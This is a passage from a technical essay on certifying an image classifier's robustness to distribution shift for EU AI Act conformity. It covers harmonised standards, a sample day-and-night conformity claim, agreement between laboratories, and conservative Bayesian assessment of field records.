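| 2 | Transparency, formerly accuracy and robustness | Draft edition dated January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | Public enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | Project began on 4 August 2026, no draft listed that month |
| 5 | Robustness | Project began on 4 August 2026, no draft listed that month |

Even DIN's own page for Part 2 still carries the old title above an abstract about transparency.

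CEN and CENELEC had planned to make the main standards available by the end of 2026, according to their October 2025 *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. To save time, a small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft with a positive public enquiry could skip the final vote, with comments from the enquiry left for the next version. A robustness part that had no listed draft in August 2026 is very unlikely to meet the end-of-2026 target.

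A vendor therefore has no harmonised robustness standard to conform to, and would have to argue directly from Article 15 that the classifier is robust enough. The future standard may not set numerical limits. The scope of the accuracy part, as given in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. A standard that applies to both medical devices and recruitment software can hardly set a common error limit of 5%, let alone a common radius. Those figures would have to come from a sector standard, a customer or the vendor's own risk assessment.

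### Road vehicles and aircraft

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) briefly surveys several standards bearing on changing conditions that safety engineers in the car industry already use. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how exposed the vehicle is to the situation and how easily the driver can control it. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, because a function is not good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to AI components, and UL 4600 gives a structure for examining the evidence behind a safety claim.

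Exposure is the part closest to this subject, since a market with longer nights exposes a vehicle to darkness more often. But an exposure rating is used only to set how much rigour development needs, and it does not bound an error rate. Salako and Muhammad's survey describes no bound over a set of distributions in any of the four.

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants for generalisation bounds, which limit how far performance on new data can fall short of performance on the training data. Standard bounds assume that the training data and the new data come from the same distribution, so they account for sampling error but not for distribution shift.

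These frameworks allow a certificate as one piece of evidence within a larger safety argument. Without a recognised method, the vendor would have to defend the set of distributions, its radius and the mathematics each time.

### A sample claim

A checkable conformity claim needs a specified requirement, a method that someone else can repeat, a decision rule and enough detail for different assessors to get comparable results. A decision rule states how the uncertainty of a measurement counts when deciding between pass and fail. The certificate for the running example that used customers' logs and a limit on untested cameras could lead to this claim:

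> With 95% confidence, version 2.3 of the classifier has an error rate of at most 4.7%, below the 5% limit, on every distribution within total variation distance 0.02 of any mixture of the day and night test distributions with at most 22% night photographs. Night runs from sunset to sunrise by the camera's clock. The test used 9,000 day and 1,000 night photographs drawn at random from the reference collection. The classifier made no errors on the day photographs and 100 on the night photographs.

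The 95% covers only the sampling error of the test, not the question of whether a particular site belongs to the set.

An assessor can recompute the 4.7% from the last sentence in a few minutes, without access to the network. Most of the assessor's work is judging the choices behind the claim, and the vendor should not make all of those choices alone.

| Choice | Who should fix it | Risk if the vendor decides alone |
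|---|---|---|
| Error limit, 5% | Customer or sector standard | The limit follows the result |
| Total variation distance | Standard, or assessor and vendor before testing | The vendor picks the most flattering distance |
| Time of day as the feature | Vendor proposes it from the documented domain, assessor tries to find others | A weakness that depends on another feature stays hidden |
| 22% and 0.02 | Site logs and installation contract | The set ends just before the classifier fails |
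| Reference collection | Independent laboratory | The test photographs are easier than real ones |

The choice of distance can determine whether a classifier passes. On the same test results, with sampling error included, the certificate is 4.6% for an unrestricted chi-squared ball of radius 0.1 and 6.1% for a Hellinger ball of radius 0.1. If a standard required only a "radius of 0.1", an assessor using the chi-squared ball would pass the classifier and one using the Hellinger ball would fail it. In the sample claim, total variation is a sensible choice because the share of photographs from untested cameras converts directly into a radius.

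The feature space is harder to settle, because the classifier's mistakes may depend on something the vendor never recorded. Suppose all 100 night errors were on 200 photographs of unlit roads, where the classifier fails half the time. At a new site, 22% of the photographs are taken at night and half of those show unlit roads. The error rate is 5.5%, although the share of night photographs is within the limit. The site is outside the set because the mix of night photographs has changed, but an assessor could not detect this from the camera clocks. The assessor should therefore check whether errors cluster within each group and, where they do, ask for a finer division.

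Shipping a different version of the classifier would also invalidate the claim. Draft Part 3 notes that deployment can change a network's numerical precision or software, and recommends testing whether the change violates the thresholds. A vendor who tests version 2.3 in full precision but ships a compressed copy needs to test the copy too.

### Would a second assessor agree?

Suppose an independent laboratory repeats the test with 1,000 new night photographs and 9,000 new day photographs. If it again finds no errors by day, it can find up to 113 errors by night before the certified error bound exceeds 5%. If the classifier's true error rate at night is 10%, the laboratory would find more than 113 night errors about 8% of the time, and would then refuse a certificate that the first laboratory had granted.

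That is a modest rate of disagreement, and more night photographs would reduce it. The rule also protects the customer. If the true night error rate were 13.5%, the rate at which the bound reaches 5%, the classifier would pass at most one test in 40. Under the draft's rule, which compares the measured figure directly with the threshold, a classifier exactly at its threshold would pass about half the time.

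Agreement between two laboratories depends on both drawing photographs from the same reference collection. In Wiesbrock's example, a vendor promises 90% accuracy for a cat and dog recogniser, but one tester would pass the system and another would fail it because they use different mixes of animals. Wiesbrock proposes that a probabilistic model of the operating conditions could serve as a requirements document, so that customer, developer and tester agree on the mix in advance.

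The grouped certificate avoids part of this problem because it uses the error rate within each group, which does not depend on the share of night photographs in the test. A laboratory that tested 5,000 photographs of each kind would estimate the same two error rates. Laboratories still have to take their night photographs from the same source. If one collects them in a lit city and another on country roads, their certificates can differ widely.

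### What would refute the claim

A high error rate in the field cannot refute the claim unless there is independent evidence that the site belongs to the set. If a site had an error rate of, say, 8%, the vendor could reply that it must be outside the set, since every distribution in the set has an error rate of at most 4.7%, and this reply would be logically correct.

There is usually no evidence that the deployment distribution lies inside an unrestricted f-divergence ball, because coarse features give only a lower bound on its distance from the reference distribution. A vendor could claim that it does with very little risk of being proved wrong, which is a serious defect in a claim that an assessor has to check.

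The vendor can improve the sample claim by adding three conditions that a site can check. The site can use camera clocks to check whether night photographs exceed 22%, and serial numbers to check whether untested cameras exceed 2%. The third condition is that the day and night photographs from tested cameras are no harder than those in the test. For the night photographs, the site can check this by measuring the error rate on a labelled sample. If the night error rate were really 20%, about 170 labelled night photographs would give a 90% chance of detecting that it exceeds the certified limit of 12%, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

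Under these conditions, the vendor has to accept that the claim fails if the third condition fails. The claim then covers any site that passes the first two checks, so the vendor can't dismiss a high error rate there by calling the site unusual. The mathematics alone doesn't support a claim this broad, so the vendor would need separate evidence that difficulty within each group stays fixed.

### Assessing the record in use

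A different approach is Bayesian inference, in which an assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs about the failure rate, and updates it with the system's record of successes and failures in operation. A full prior is hard to defend because two assessors may choose different ones and reach different conclusions. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Muhammad extend, the assessor states only a few beliefs and then finds the prior that fits them and gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

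Distributionally robust certification searches over distributions of inputs for the worst case, and conservative Bayesian inference searches over beliefs about the failure rate. In the simplest version, the assessor has confidence a that the error rate is at most some engineering target b₁, and wants to know how confident to be that it is at most b, a weaker limit. Suppose n labelled photographs from the site contain no errors. The most pessimistic prior puts probability a on an error rate of exactly b₁, the value in the good range that explains a clean record least well. It puts the rest just above b, where a clean record is most probable among the unacceptable values. Updating on the record gives

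$$\Pr(q\le b\mid\text{no errors})\ \ge\ \frac{a(1-b_1)^n}{a(1-b_1)^n+(1-a)(1-b)^n},$$

where q is the error rate at the site. With a target of 1% and a limit of 5%, the number of error-free photographs needed for 95% confidence depends strongly on the prior confidence:

| Prior confidence that the error rate is at most 1% | Error-free photographs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 125 |
| 50% | 72 |
| 80% | 38 |

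The ordinary confidence limit requires 59, whatever the assessor believed beforehand. With this formula, an assessor who has no prior confidence in the target can never gain any confidence in the claim, so the source of the prior confidence matters. Salako and Muhammad mention experience with similar earlier systems, and the vendor's ordinary test could be another source. But a test on the original distribution is only indirect evidence about the new site, so an assessor who relies on it should lower the prior confidence.

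Salako and Muhammad's main result is that failure records without enough detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. Logs often show that a failure happened but not which kind, such as whether a safety monitor in an autonomous vehicle intervened needlessly or missed a danger. Salako and Muhammad derive worst-case confidence bounds with and without uncertainty about the types of failure, so that an assessor can measure the effect of the missing detail.

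The problem can arise in the running example. Suppose staff label 300 photographs from a site and log four classifier errors. The classifier can mistake cars for trucks or trucks for cars, and the assessor believes that each mistake has a rate of at least 0.25%. The assessor also gives even odds that the total error rate is at most 1%. If the log contains only the number of errors, the most pessimistic prior gives 98.9% confidence that the error rate is at most 5%. If the log also shows that all four errors were cars mistaken for trucks, that confidence falls to 61%.

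The extra detail lowers the confidence because the assessor's beliefs leave open which mistake a good classifier makes more often. Under the most pessimistic prior, a good classifier can be one that mostly mistakes trucks for cars, so four cars mistaken for trucks are evidence of a bad classifier. With two errors of each kind, the confidence would be 98.9% again. An assessor who sees only the total gets that same 98.9%, even if the errors were unevenly split.

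Keeping detailed records can be expensive. Salako and Muhammad describe a log of every decision by the monitor, with the software version, the sensor data and the operating conditions. Someone then has to determine the right answer in each case, which is much harder than labelling photographs. If the monitor made the vehicle brake, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to reconstruct it by simulation.

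Shift remains a problem even with operating data. The method assumes that the cases are independent and come from a stable operational profile and a fixed set of conditions, such as dry city streets by day at a certain speed. A record from the vendor's first sites is therefore weak evidence about performance at the night site until labelled photographs from that site are available. Salako and Muhammad also acknowledge that successive decisions may be related, so independence is at best approximate.

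This method needs a record from the site, so it cannot support a decision made before installation. One response is to deploy in stages. Salako and Muhammad cite work on "confidence bootstrapping" for autonomous vehicles, in which a small early deployment limits the risk while safe operation builds confidence for the next stage. A certificate could justify the first stage at a new site, and the site's own record could gradually replace the certificate.

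### Pass mark, supporting evidence or neither

The case for using a certificate as pass/fail evidence is that it gives a number to compare with a limit, accounts for sampling error and needs only the test record. An assessor can repeat the calculation exactly. Few other robustness methods offer all of this. Under Draft Part 3, two of the methods, based on separability and curvature, can be used only to compare models, not to assess a model in absolute terms.

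For error rates over an unrestricted f-divergence ball, however, the certificate is only a stricter limit on ordinary test error, which a standard could state without mentioning distributions. The draft also distinguishes performance from robustness, which concerns how performance changes under altered conditions. A number that depends only on test error cannot show robustness, so such a certificate is a poor basis for a robustness claim even when it is valid.

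A certificate over named groups depends on which groups the mistakes fall in, so it provides evidence about robustness to a change in the mix. It could decide a pass or fail for that one kind of shift if the standard fixes the groups and limits. It could not replace the draft's required tests, because the developer has to test perturbations such as fog and a new lens separately, and a certificate about day and night covers neither. The draft would also compare performance on the night photographs with a separate threshold. The classifier's error rate is 10% at night and close to zero by day, so it would fail if that threshold allowed a drop of 4 points, even though its average error rate stays below 5% at every site in the certified set.

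There are two fair objections to either use of certificates when the set is an unrestricted ball with a radius large enough to cover natural shifts. The radius is a matter of judgement, and a bound loose enough to be safe may reject good products. Both objections are much weaker when the vendor defines the set by quantities in the site's logs. The draft's own procedure also requires judgement, since a developer has to choose the perturbations and the thresholds, and tests on chosen perturbations give no information about mixtures that nobody tried.

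A certificate is probably most useful for justifying the thresholds. The draft requires developers to justify them but doesn't specify how. With the 5% limit, at most 22% night photographs and at most 2% from untested cameras, the same calculation gives a maximum night error rate of 13.5%. If the contract allowed 40% night photographs, the threshold would be 7.4%, and the classifier, with a certified limit of 12%, would fail. An assessor can follow this reasoning from the customer's requirement to the pass mark for each condition and dispute any step. The developer then tests the classifier on night photographs, fog and the new lens, and includes the certificate, test results and monitoring plan in the safety case.
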